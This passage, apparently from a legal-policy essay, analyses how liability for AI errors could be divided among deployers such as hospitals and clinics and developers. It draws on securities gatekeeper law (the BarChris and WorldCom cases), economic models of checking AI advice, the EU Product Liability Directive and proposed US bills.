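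The banks asked Cote to rule that they could rely on Andersen. She ruled that they could rely on the annual accounts, which Andersen had audited, unless they had reason for doubt. Andersen had only reviewed the quarterly accounts, which involves much less testing of the company's records, and then sent the banks "comfort letters" to report that it had noticed no problems. For those accounts, the banks needed a reasonable investigation of their own. The letters would be important evidence of such an investigation but were not enough by themselves.

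An accountant's opinion counts as an expert's under section 11 only if it results from a full audit and appears in the registration statement with the accountant's written consent. Consenting makes the accountant liable too, so an underwriter can rely only on an expert who may also have to pay damages.

Even then, a "red flag" ends the right to rely on the expert. Cote defined it as any information that strips a defendant of its confidence in the audited figures, whether or not it points to fraud. By the investors' calculations, WorldCom's line costs were a much smaller share of its revenue than those of its closest competitors, Sprint and AT&T. Cote held that a jury could treat this as a red flag, though the figures were public and nobody else had raised the alarm. A jury could also treat WorldCom's failure to write down the value of its networks as a red flag, since both competitors had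 done so. She rejected a third proposed red flag, that the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had pledged nearly all his WorldCom shares as security for personal loans. The pledge gave him a strong motive to keep the share price up, but the banks had no reason to think him dishonest.

A bank that has seen a red flag and remains unsatisfied must, in Cote's words, "demand disclosure, withdraw from the underwriting process, or bear the risk of liability". A bank that made no reasonable investigation cannot argue that an investigation would have found nothing, however well the managers hid the fraud. The law does not hold a bank liable if it investigated properly and was still deceived.

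Cote left it to a jury to decide whether the banks had been careless, but the banks settled first. Citigroup had already agreed to pay about $2.6 billion, and BLB&G's *In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*, a page by the investors' lawyers, refers to settlements totaling $6.1 billion.

### A due diligence defence for a hospital

A legislature could make a hospital liable for harm from its diagnostic software unless the hospital proves that it investigated the software reasonably. Much of that defence could be drawn from the two cases. The vendor is in the position of BarChris's managers, since it knows the product best and wants to sell it.

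The hospital would first get written answers from the vendor about whose scans the vendor tested the software on, which scanners produced them, what share of tumours the software missed in each group of patients, and what each new version changed. It would also ask people with no stake in the sale, such as radiologists at other hospitals that use the software. The underwriters in *Feit v. Leasco* (1971), who "just barely" proved their defence, had questioned the company's main bank as well as its managers.

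After BarChris, answers alone would not be enough. The hospital would also have to test the software, for example by running it on old scans with known diagnoses. Say the vendor reports that the software marks 94 percent of tumours, but it marks only 85 in a set of 100 scans with confirmed tumours. The margin of error is about 7 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The reason may be harmless, such as a set with unusually small tumours, but the hospital has to find it. Recording the result as a pass without doing so would repeat Berardi's mistake. The hospital would also have to test its radiologists with planted errors, because a miss by the software harms the patient only if the radiologist misses the tumour too.

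The hospital could skip some of its own testing if it could rely on an expert. By analogy with Cote's conditions, the expert would be an independent body that did its own tests on the version of the software the hospital uses and agreed in writing to be liable for its report. A vendor's summary of its own tests would carry about as much weight as a comfort letter. Independent experts willing to accept liability may be hard to find. When Congress exposed credit-rating agencies to section 11 liability in 2010, they refused to let issuers cite their ratings, and Langenbucher opposes strict liability for certifiers of AI. Without such an expert, the hospital would have to do all the testing itself or with others.

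Because the burden of proof is on the hospital, a test that it cannot document will not help it in court. It would need to log its test results, the software version, the marks on each scan, the radiologist's decision and the reason for overruling a mark. It should write these records at the time, unlike the WorldCom banks' memorandum for the first sale, which is dated two days after the sale. The hospital would have to keep the logs for as long as patients can sue, not just for the six months in the EU AI Act.

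The WorldCom case also suggests what the hospital's red flags would look like:

- A figure is too good. If rival products miss 12 percent of tumours and this one is supposed to miss 3, the hospital should find out why.
- An assurance disappears. Andersen's 2001 comfort letters lacked the usual sentence that it knew of no changes needed to bring the quarterly figures into line with accounting rules. A banker and a lawyer noticed, but another banker advised against getting "too vocal" about it. A hospital should react if the vendor's report on a new version no longer mentions older scanners.
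- Insiders act on doubts they do not share. Several of the banks had lowered WorldCom's credit rating internally in February 2001, and some then bought protection against its default while they prepared to sell its bonds. The hospital's version would be radiologists who ignore the software's marks on certain scans while the hospital advertises it to patients.

Once the hospital has seen a red flag, it can get the vendor to explain or fix the problem, stop using the software for the affected patients, or carry on and pay for the harm. Someone on its staff needs the authority to switch the software off. Lack of time would not excuse the hospital. When new rules let large companies sell bonds within hours, underwriters complained that they could no longer investigate properly, and the Securities and Exchange Commission replied that nobody compels an underwriter to go ahead before it has finished.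 The hospital would face a similar problem if the vendor installed an update overnight, so it would need a contract that lets it delay updates until it has tested them.

The analogy is weaker in that an underwriter investigates a single sale, whereas the hospital's software produces outputs every day. A defence modelled on section 11 fits the claim that the hospital chose or supervised the software badly, while malpractice law would still govern how the radiologist read a particular scan.

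The drafter also has to decide whether to copy Cote's rule that an investigation is compulsory even if it would have found nothing. Under ordinary negligence law, a patient has to show that a proper check would have prevented the harm, which is very hard to prove about software. Under Cote's rule, a hospital that skipped its tests would be liable even for errors that no test would have revealed. That is harsh on the hospital, but it gives hospitals a strong incentive to test and saves the patient from having to prove a hypothetical. A patient whose tumour was missed despite the hospital's careful testing would still get nothing from the hospital. A defrauded investor who cannot recover from a careful gatekeeper can turn to the issuer, which has no due diligence defence, so the hospital's defence is easier to justify if the vendor is liable without fault.

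### Strict liability with a limit

Some scholars think courts should stop asking whether gatekeepers were careful. Three years before the WorldCom ruling, the law professor Frank Partnoy argued in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* that due diligence defences lead banks, auditors and law firms to spend money on activities that mainly help them win later lawsuits, and lead everyone to spend more arguing about those activities. Meanwhile, he argued, gatekeepers were missing fraud in a growing number of cases. One example was Aurora Foods, whose managers were accused of fooling their auditors by disabling accounting software and keeping a second set of books. Partnoy thought that money spent on establishing whether the auditors were careful in such a case does society almost no good.

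Partnoy would make gatekeepers strictly liable for a percentage of whatever the issuer pays in a fraud settlement or judgment. Each gatekeeper would agree on its percentage with the issuer and disclose it before the sale. The law would set only a minimum, such as one to five percent or the gatekeeper's fee.

John Coffee proposed a different limit in 2004. According to *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (Partnoy, 2004), Coffee would make gatekeepers other than attorneys insurers of their certifications, but cap their liability at a multiple, such as ten, of the highest annual revenue they had recently earned from the client. Both scholars reject the older view that a gatekeeper's concern for its reputation is enough. Partnoy adds that a firm may rationally use up its reputation, like any other asset, when the profit from doing so exceeds the cost.

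Partnoy's reply to Coffee contains enough figures to compare the two proposals. The average audit fee in a study of 1,240 American companies was 1.3 million dollars a year, so Coffee's cap would be 13 million. The table applies that cap and a ten percent share under Partnoy's plan to three sizes of securities settlement from 2002. For simplicity, it uses the same fee for all three, though very large companies pay much more.

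| Settlement in 2002 | Auditor pays under Coffee's cap | Auditor pays under Partnoy's ten percent |
|---|---|---|
| Median: 6.8 million dollars | 6.8 million | 0.68 million |
| Average: 24.3 million dollars | 13 million | 2.43 million |
| Largest: 490 million dollars | 13 million | 49 million |

An auditor pays more under Coffee's plan than under Partnoy's until the settlement reaches 130 million dollars, and less after that. Partnoy notes that a legislature could set the percentage so that the average bill is the same under both plans. At ten percent, though, the bills differ fivefold in the average case.

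Partnoy's main objection is that a multiple of fees is unrelated to the harm, so gatekeepers would take too much care over small frauds and too little over large ones. This is right about large frauds. It is right about small ones only if the gatekeeper must pay the full multiple even for a 100-dollar fraud, whereas a gatekeeper whose liability is capped would pay 100 dollars. Partnoy also objects that "revenue" is hard to define and easy to manipulate. The audited companies in that study paid their auditors a further 3.2 million dollars a year on average for consulting, and counting it would raise the cap from 13 to 45 million.

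Coffee's objections to Partnoy's proposal concern the bargaining. Four audit firms dominate the market and might all offer the minimum percentage. Investors might ignore the percentage during a boom. Managers might prefer a gatekeeper with little to lose, since it would be easier to talk into risky practices. Partnoy concedes that this last objection is serious and therefore wants a legal minimum.

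Percentage liability is also weak when the issuer is bankrupt, because Partnoy bases the gatekeeper's share on what the issuer actually pays. If an AI software vendor goes bankrupt after its product has harmed many patients, ten percent of what it pays could be almost nothing. A statute would have to base the share on the patients' losses instead.

Neither formula transfers easily to the clinic with the message assistant. The clinic's 100-dollar check prevents an expected harm of 500 dollars. With ten percent of the liability, the clinic saves only 50 dollars by checking, so it won't check unless the vendor, which bears the rest, pays it to. Without that payment, the clinic's share would have to exceed 20 percent to make checking worthwhile. Under a fee multiple, the result depends on who counts as the client. If the base is the 150 dollars a year that the clinic earns from this patient,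 the cap is 1,500 dollars and the clinic's expected liability is 75 dollars, so it again skips the check. If the base is all the revenue from patients who use the message service, the cap will rarely matter. For an airline whose chatbot answers questions free of charge, the cap would be zero.

#### Letting the gatekeeper choose

Kraakman favoured fault-based duties for underwriters, while the law professor Stephen Choi looked for a middle course. *Market Lessons for Gatekeepers* (Choi, 1998) first suggested that the government publish certifiers' past records, so that customers would pay less to those who screen badly. Where certifiers might cheat, Choi proposed "self-tailored liability". A certifier would tell the government the screening procedures and accuracy it promises, could commit to them for a fixed period, and would face civil or even criminal penalties for breaking the promise.

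A hospital might promise that its radiologists will catch at least 80 percent of planted errors, and pay a penalty if a test shows that they don't. The court would then check a number instead of working out a standard of care. Choi's argument holds where contracts connect everyone affected, which is roughly true of a hospital and its patients. But a job applicant rejected by a screening tool has no contract with the employer, and cannot reward a better promise by applying only to careful firms. Even patients rarely compare hospitals on such figures, so a self-chosen standard would probably need a legal minimum, as Partnoy's percentage does.

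### Physical injury and bad advice

The law professor Kyle Logue would choose the rule by the type of harm. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, a 2026 article, proposes that manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries that arise from the use of AI, whether or not anyone was at fault. Logue's case rests on three conditions:

- The business is the party that can avoid the harm most cheaply among those whom the law can influence.
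- Consumers have little reason to be careful. They misjudge risks, and their health insurers do not charge them more for using risky AI products.
- The remaining risk strikes people individually, so insurers can cover it and businesses can include the cost in their prices.

Logue sketches a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation, with fixed benefits, claims before an administrative body instead of a court, and no state lawsuits over the harms it covers. For financial and legal AI, Logue would keep fault-based duties but make them stricter, and reserve strict liability for failures of execution, such as software buying the wrong shares. This is because the remaining risk of investment advice is market risk. A crash hits all customers at once, so no insurer can spread the loss, and the adviser cannot prevent it.

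The reasoning is persuasive for investment advice but fits legal work less well. If a drafting tool leaves a crucial clause out of one client's contract, only that client loses, and lawyers already insure against such losses. Physical harm can be correlated too. If 200 hospitals use the same software and an update makes it miss tumours in patients with a certain implant, many patients could be injured at once. Logue's third condition is therefore a better guide for someone drafting a liability rule than the distinction between physical and financial harm.

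A no-fault scheme would also be hard to apply to diagnosis. Workers' compensation is simple partly because a fall at work is easy to identify, but a patient with a missed tumour was already ill. Officials would have to decide how much of the patient's condition "arises from" the software, which raises the same benchmark problem as strict liability. An injury caused by a robot during an operation would be much easier to assess.

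In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey also doubt that one rule can suit every use of AI. They expect negligence, product liability, strict liability and special statutes each to govern some applications. They also argue that courts can apply ordinary rules despite AI's opacity, because a court can judge whether a company's conduct was reasonable, or a product's design defective, without knowing how the system reached its answer. The due diligence defence works this way, since it concerns what the hospital asked, tested and did.

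### What gatekeepers did when the rules changed

The argument over standards assumes that gatekeepers change their behaviour when their liability changes. *Recent Developments Under Securities Regulations in the United States*, a contemporary note in the *Alberta Law Review*, reports that after the BarChris decision lawyers, accountants and underwriters began to investigate more thoroughly and raising money became more expensive. These are the impressions of people in the field, not measurements, and the note does not address whether the extra work caught more false statements.

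Auditors are easier to study, because one of their decisions is public. An auditor who doubts that a client will survive the next year has to say so in its report, and researchers can later see which companies went bankrupt without a warning. In 1995 Congress made securities fraud suits harder to bring. It also generally made defendants who had not knowingly broken the law liable for only their own share of the loss, instead of all of it. Geiger and Raghunandan found in a 2001 study of bankrupt companies that auditors were less likely to have given the warning after the reform. A later study by the same researchers and Rama found that warnings became more common again after Enron collapsed in late 2001.

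Before-and-after comparisons cannot separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes, such as the stock market boom of the late 1990s. Comparing American states helps, because some let many more outsiders sue a careless auditor than others do. Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016) found that auditors were more likely to warn about financially troubled clients in states where auditors faced greater liability. The two kinds of study have different weaknesses but similar results, so greater liability probably does make auditors more likely to warn.

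But auditors who fear lawsuits can warn more often without auditing any better, and a company that would have survived may lose its lenders because of a warning. Studies of bankrupt companies measure something like a detection rate and leave out false alarms. Similarly, stricter liability for deployers could lead reviewers to block more outputs without getting better at telling good ones from bad.

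The WorldCom case shows that even a well-known rule may have little effect. In a 1998 guide still in force at the time of the first sale, J.P. Morgan told its bankers not to take a company's statements at face value. The bank knew what BarChris required, yet it relied on a few phone calls when it took part in two enormous sales. It had strong reasons to please WorldCom, which gave banks a bigger role in the 2001 sale if they lent it more. It probably also had little fear of paying damages. Partnoy noted in 2001 that underwriters rarely paid them for securities fraud, partly because issuers generally agreed to reimburse them. A hospital's duty to investigate its software would likewise lose much of its force if the vendor agreed to reimburse the hospital for whatever it had to pay.

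## Dividing liability between deployers and developers

If a vendor promises to reimburse a hospital for AI errors, the hospital has less reason to look for errors, but the vendor has more reason to prevent them. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) weighs these two effects in an economic model where the user can check the AI's advice before acting and the developer can spend money to make that advice more accurate. In this model, who should pay for an undetected error depends on how well the user checks and how good the AI already is.

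### A surgeon who can check the advice

The user in the model is an expert, such as a doctor, lawyer or architect, who chooses between a safe course and a risky one. Suppose an operation is worth $10,000 to a surgeon, but 30 percent of patients have a hidden condition that would make it cause $100,000 of harm. Without further information, the surgeon should not operate, because the expected harm of $30,000 exceeds the $10,000 gain.

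An AI system advises a surgeon for or against operating. Its reliability, r, is the probability that it analyses the case properly, in which case its recommendation is right. Otherwise it hallucinates and its recommendation is right half the time, so a system with a reliability of 0.8 is right 90 percent of the time. If it advises against operating, the surgeon does not operate. If it advises operating, the surgeon can operate at once or first spend 1,000 dollars on a check. The check detects a hallucination with probability m, the detection rate, and never flags a sound recommendation. A surgeon who finds a hallucination does not operate.

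Now suppose the surgeon must pay for any harm and, to keep things simple, has no reputation to lose. The surgeon then bears every cost and benefit of the decision, so whatever is best for the surgeon is also best overall. Let V be the benefit of the operation, H the harm, q the chance of the hidden condition and k the cost of checking. A surgeon who operated without advice would lose A = qH − V on average, which is 20,000 dollars here. The surgeon checks favourable recommendations when the system's reliability lies between these limits:

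lower limit = ((1 − m)A + k) ÷ ((1 − m)A + k + 2(1 − q)(V − k))

upper limit = (mA − k) ÷ (mA − k + 2(1 − q)k)

With a detection rate of 0.6 and amounts in thousands of dollars, the lower limit is 9 ÷ 21.6, or 0.42, and the upper limit is 11 ÷ 12.4, or 0.89. Below the lower limit, the advice is too poor to act on even after a check. Above the upper limit, hallucinations are so rare that checking for them costs more than it saves.

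| Detection rate | Does not operate | Checks, then decides | Operates without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | reliability below 0.42 | 0.42 to 0.89 | above 0.89 |
| 0.2 | below 0.57 | 0.57 to 0.68 | above 0.68 |
| 0.1 | below 0.59 | never | above 0.59 |

With these figures, checking is never worthwhile at a detection rate below 0.15. Some real reviewers fall below that rate, such as the programmers who repaired 8 percent of the silent defects in the hardest task of the coding experiment. Making such reviewers liable would not lead them to check.

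Because of the upper limit, a more reliable system can harm more patients. When the system's reliability is 0.88, a surgeon whose checks catch 60 percent of hallucinations still checks the output, and 0.72 percent of patients are harmed. If the vendor raises reliability to 0.89, the surgeon stops checking and the share harmed more than doubles, to 1.65 percent.

De Chiara and colleagues would still count this as efficient. At the limit, checking the recommendations for 1,000 patients costs about 677,000 dollars, since the system recommends surgery for about 677 of them. The checks prevent about ten injuries, which saves about 1,016,000 dollars. They also stop about 34 operations worth 10,000 dollars each, about 24 of which would have gone well. The net saving of about 677,000 dollars equals the cost of checking. This assumes that 100,000 dollars fully compensates for each injury. If the true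 harm is 200,000 dollars, the surgeon should keep checking until reliability reaches 0.95.

### What the developer does with no liability

Deployer liability gives the surgeon the right incentives but gives the developer no incentive to improve the system. The surgeon cannot see an improvement before buying and expects the developer not to make one, so the surgeon pays only for the baseline accuracy that everyone knows about. Since an improvement would cost the developer money and bring in none, the developer invests nothing.

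If the developer pays for the harm, raising reliability by one percentage point saves it 150 dollars per patient, provided nobody checks the tool's recommendations. But without a reputation to protect, the surgeon operates on every favourable recommendation and never checks. At a reliability of 0.5, this would harm 7.5 percent of patients, compared with 3 percent under deployer liability. The developer would lose money on each sale at that reliability, so it would price the tool too high for anyone to buy, even though the tool could have been useful with checks.

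When surgeons care about their reputation, developer liability can also make them too cautious. A surgeon who knows they will not bother to check the tool's output may avoid using it.

Better checking can also weaken the developer's incentive to improve reliability. If the developer is liable but the surgeon still checks and catches 60 percent of hallucinations, a point of extra reliability saves the developer only 60 dollars per patient, because the surgeon would have stopped most of those errors. Its total value is 108 dollars per patient, because the surgeon can also go ahead with more operations that turn out well. The developer would therefore not make an improvement that costs 100 dollars per patient, even though it would be worthwhile.

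Which rule is better therefore changes as the technology improves. Deployer liability can do better only where it gets the deployer to check, which in the example means a reliability between 0.42 and 0.89. Once the system is so reliable that checking is pointless, deployer liability has no advantage, while developer liability still rewards further improvement. De Chiara and colleagues show that developer liability becomes the better rule somewhat below the upper limit of that range. It also does better for low-risk decisions, where the expert would be right to act even without advice, because the expert then behaves the same way under both rules.

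### Shifting liability to the developer after a check

The third rule makes the expert liable if the expert did not check the AI's output, and the developer liable if the expert did. This gives experts such as surgeons a strong reason to check, and keeps some pressure on the developer when they do.

Moving liability to the developer when the deployer checks makes deployers check too much. A surgeon with a detection rate of 0.6 would keep checking until the AI's reliability reached 0.94 instead of 0.89. At a reliability of 0.92, checking costs 684 dollars per patient and saves only 480, but the surgeon still does it to avoid liability. Above 0.94, the surgeon stops checking, the developer is no longer liable, and nobody pays for improvements. Plain developer liability is better at that stage.

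The rule also depends on good evidence. If a court can verify that a check took place but not what it found, a surgeon with no reputation at stake has a reason to check only to avoid liability, and would operate even after finding a hallucination because the developer will pay. If the court can verify the result, a different problem arises for low-risk decisions. A surgeon whose check exposes a hallucination remains liable, so checking gives the most protection to surgeons who are worst at finding hallucinations, even though their checks accomplish little.

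A legislature could instead split the loss. If the surgeon and the developer each pay half, the surgeon's expected liability falls by half, and the surgeon checks when the AI's reliability is between 0.19 and 0.59, rather than between 0.42 and 0.89. At a reliability of 0.8, the surgeon would now operate without checking and harm 3 percent of patients instead of 1.2 percent, but the developer would have a stronger incentive to invest in accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues do not name a best split, because it depends on whether checking or accuracy matters more.

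### What the results depend on

The most important assumption is that buyers cannot see how accurate a system is. If accuracy were public, surgeons would pay more for better systems, and deployer liability would give both sides the right incentives. Independent testing can therefore partly replace developer liability. A hospital that runs the software on old scans before buying it, as a due diligence defence would require, can see how accurate it is.

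De Chiara and colleagues also treat the detection rate as fixed, but people catch a smaller share of errors when errors become rare. If a surgeon's detection rate fell from 0.6 to 0.3 by the time the system's reliability reached 0.85, checking would stop being worthwhile at a reliability of 0.78. Developer liability would therefore become the better rule for less advanced systems than their model implies.

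In the model, injured patients always recover their full loss, and both companies can always pay. If only half of the injured patients claimed, deployer liability would affect the surgeon in the same way as the half share above, but without the benefit of a developer paying the rest. The model also has only one developer, so it cannot show whether competition would encourage accuracy, and the two sides cannot reallocate the loss by contract.

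### The case for making developers pay

The clearest case for developer liability is the clinic's heart-risk score. The clinic cannot detect a flaw in the score, so making the clinic liable would lead neither to checks nor to a better score. The developer, however, can retrain the system.

Kretschmer and colleagues would allocate liability by the source of the harm. They distinguish between data that has gone out of date because the world has changed and data that someone has deliberately altered to influence the system's outputs. They also want firms to know what their inputs were and how to retrain a system after a breach of the law. Under this approach, the developer would be liable for a heart-risk score that doesn't account for ten years of better medicines, and the clinic would be liable if it entered patients' blood pressure in the wrong units.

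Another reason is that many deployers cannot pay for the harm they cause. De Chiara and colleagues cite a 2005 result by the economists Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier on products that injure third parties. Hay and Spier found that users should be liable if they have enough money and can see how safe the product is, but that having manufacturers cover whatever users cannot pay may be desirable. If a clinic with 1,500 dollars in assets caused a 10,000-dollar injury, the product firm would then owe the remaining 8,500 dollars. With a 5 percent chance of harm per message, the firm would expect to pay 425 dollars, so it would run the 5-dollar screen against a database of drug interactions.

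Blame may also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A nurse who approves AI-written drafts is in that position. A vendor can strengthen its defence in court by adding a button marked "reviewed", even if the button does not improve the drafts.

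Developer liability also has drawbacks. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* warns that it may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, because their findings can become evidence against them. Society depends on developers to discover these risks, so the article calls for regulation that empowers the government or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating them.

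Developers also decide what their systems record. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) analyses AI that acts as a doctor, and argues that the right liability rule depends on which causes of harm a court can distinguish using the medical record. If the record doesn't show whether the AI made a mistake or the patient failed to take the medicine, making the AI's owner pay also insures careless patients. Chan adds that developers may design the record with future lawsuits in mind. A statute that shifts liability according to who checked the AI's output should therefore specify what is logged, rather than leave that to the vendor.

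### When it takes two parties to stop an error

Often neither the deployer nor the developer can prevent the harm alone. According to Tuch's 2010 article *Multiple Gatekeepers*, the legal literature on auditors and underwriters long overlooked this situation, assuming that a single gatekeeper watched each transaction or that each of several could deter fraud independently. In practice, lawyers, bankers and accountants divide the work, and how well each does its part affects what the others can achieve. Tuch compares them with joint tortfeasors, people who together cause one injury, and identifies gaps in American securities law that result from this division of work.

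WorldCom's quarterly accounts, which the auditor had only reviewed and the banks took on trust, fell into such a gap.

The clinic and its product firm can leave a similar gap. Suppose the firm knows which drug questions its assistant tends to get wrong, and the clinic can have a pharmacist check those replies. Per message, the warning costs the firm 20 dollars and the check costs the clinic 100. Together they prevent the whole expected harm of 500 dollars, but either alone prevents nothing. As before, the clinic will pay for the check only if it bears more than 20 percent of the loss, but now the firm must also bear more than 4 percent to have a reason to warn the clinic.

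Even an equal split may fail, because the firm will not spend its 20 dollars if it believes that clinics ignore its warnings, and a clinic will not pay a pharmacist to wait for useful warnings if it has learned not to expect any. Tuch suggests reforms that would compel gatekeepers to cooperate. For AI, these could require developers to tell deployers about known failures, and deployers to act on what they receive and report errors back.

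Joint and several liability lets an injured patient collect the whole loss from any one liable party, which can then claim contributions from the others. The patient does not have to work out whether the model, the product firm's instructions or the clinic's review failed, and does not lose out if one of the parties is bankrupt. But a wealthy developer may end up paying for a clinic's carelessness, which gives surgeons less reason to check the model's output. The developer's right to recover from the clinic reduces this problem if the clinic has the money.

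### Moving the loss by contract

Companies can often change how the law divides liability between them by using an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to reimburse another for a liability. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers who are sued for copyright infringement over the output of its AI tools. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise encourages customers to adopt the product and can also commit Microsoft to investing in avoiding infringement, because Microsoft will bear the cost. The promise covers only customers who use the filters built into Microsoft's products, so it resembles a private version of the conditional rule.

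Contract terms can also shift losses to customers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Many AI developers tell users that their models make mistakes and that users should verify the output, which may reduce the developers' liability. A vendor may also cap its liability at a year's fees. A clinic that pays 6,000 dollars a year and faces a million-dollar claim could then recover at most 6,000 dollars from the vendor.

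A small clinic usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms, so the contract is unlikely to assign liability to the party that can prevent the harm. A fully indemnified clinic could also lose its reason to check the AI's outputs, so a legislature could let the vendor reimburse only part of the loss.

American law already passes some responsibility from manufacturers to doctors. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug generally meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the prescribing doctor, who knows the patient, understands the warning and decides whether the drug is suitable. If the doctor ignores the warning, the patient's claim is against the doctor.

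An AI developer might argue that a clinic is in the doctor's position. The argument is good if the developer tells the clinic that its model often misses interactions with blood thinners, because the clinic can then send those questions to a pharmacist. It is weak if the developer warns only that "AI can make mistakes", which gives the clinic nothing to act on. The doctrine concerns warnings, so it would not normally excuse a defective design. Nor would it normally cover a hidden flaw in a risk score, because the developer has not warned anyone about it.

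### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), places most of the burden on developers by holding software manufacturers liable without fault. Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

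In the clinic's case, the product firm is the manufacturer of the assistant. The company that built the language model may also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component. If both are liable, the patient can claim the whole loss from either. The nurse's failure to catch the error does not reduce what the companies owe the patient, although national law may let them seek a contribution from the clinic. The companies cannot limit their liability to the patient by contract, but they can agree with each other on who ultimately pays. This is close to developer liability in the model, while the clinic's duty rests on malpractice law.

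A deployer can become a manufacturer itself in three ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the product and so presents itself as the manufacturer.
- It develops the software for its own use.
- It substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Unless product-safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee it in its risk assessment and it raises the risk or changes the hazard.

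A hospital that retrains a general chatbot to recommend drug doses could well meet the last test. It would be liable only for defects connected with the part it changed.

The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but courts can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court must also presume the defect or the causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. That defence might cover some hidden flaws, but probably not one that a competent review of the training data would reveal. The company cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect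 arose after the sale if the cause was a software update under its control or the lack of a safety update.

The Directive compensates people only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data. It does not cover an airline passenger's lost refund, a rejected job application or money that an AI agent spends badly. The preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product, so a vendor may argue that a wrong answer about ibuprofen is bad information rather than defective software. Courts will have to decide whether vendors can use that argument when their software's purpose is to give medical answers.

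Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December. By mid-August, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws and at least eight other states had published bills. Finland's draft omits the defence for undiscoverable defects, and Denmark's makes distributors liable unless they prove that neither they nor anyone further up the supply chain was careless.

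Austria was even later. Its government had not yet put a bill before parliament on 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) reported that day in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Individuals generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until it is written into national law, so Austrian patients may have to wait for the new rights.

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have helped with some of the losses that the product rules leave out. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for the directive's return in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act is enough. For now, liability for those losses depends on each country's ordinary law.

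### Three American bills

Members of the US Congress have proposed very different ways to divide liability. The *RISE Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give AI developers immunity from civil suits when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and financial advisers use their products to serve clients. To qualify, according to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025*, a developer would have to publish and keep up to date a model card, which describes the model and its performance, and a model specification, which sets out how the model should behave. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Lummis explained that professionals would still have a duty to verify outputs and stand behind their advice.

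The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, takes the opposite approach. A Senate Judiciary Committee summary lists four grounds for suing developers: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and an unreasonably dangerous product. Deployers would be liable only if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Individuals and state and federal attorneys general could sue. According to the National Law Review, the bill would cover harm that occurred before its enactment. A separate title deals with unconscionable limits on liability, which is relevant to vendors' standard terms.

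The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to a December 2026 report in Transformer, an AI policy publication. It responds to a different danger from the clinic's, namely AI agents that act on their own and harm strangers before any deployer can review what they do. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan Senate push that would go further by imposing civil and criminal liability on users of advanced models as well as their makers.

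| Proposal | Who pays for an AI error | What the deployer must do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | The professional, if careless; the developer is immune if it meets the conditions | Verify outputs | Not law; referred to the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | The developer, on product liability grounds | Avoid substantial modification and intentional misuse | Not law; referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025, with more cosponsors since March 2026 |
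| SAFE AI Act | The developer, for unintended actions against third parties | Not the main target | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The RISE Act and the AI LEAD Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first.

The RISE Act comes closest to the deployer liability that De Chiara and colleagues analyse, and its disclosure conditions address the weakness they found. If a model card showed buyers how accurate a system is, developers would have a commercial reason to improve its accuracy. But the card would need to report accuracy on the buyer's own tasks. For example, a score on medical exam questions is weak evidence of how accurately a system replies to patients who take blood thinners.

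The AI LEAD Act has the opposite weakness. It would give developers a reason to make their products accurate but impose few duties on a clinic that uses a product as intended, so the clinic's reason to check outputs would have to come from malpractice law. The two bills differ most for the patients with the faulty heart-risk score. Under the AI LEAD Act, they could sue the developer for a defective design. Under the RISE Act, the developer would probably be immune if it had met the conditions, and a careful doctor would not be negligent, so the patients could not recover damages from either.

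## Estimating the costs and limiting them

Lawmakers who choose between developers and deployers are deciding who pays after an injury, but a duty also costs people whom no AI system would have harmed. Before requiring the clinic to check its assistant's drafts, a legislator has to estimate five costs:

- Checking. The nurse's reviews cost the clinic 50,000 dollars a year.
- Good outputs blocked. If a day's wait costs 20 dollars to each of the 490 patients whose good replies the nurse holds back, they lose 9,800 dollars.
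- Useful services withdrawn. The clinic may stop answering drug questions online, and patients then lose whatever the correct answers were worth to them.
- Higher prices. The clinic or its vendor may pass the cost of staff, damages and insurance on to customers.
- Small deployers leaving. Testing the software and documenting the tests might cost 20,000 dollars a year at any size. A hospital that sends 200,000 replies pays 10 cents for each, and a village practice that sends 2,000 pays 10 dollars. If each draft saves 3 dollars of staff time, the practice gives up the assistant.

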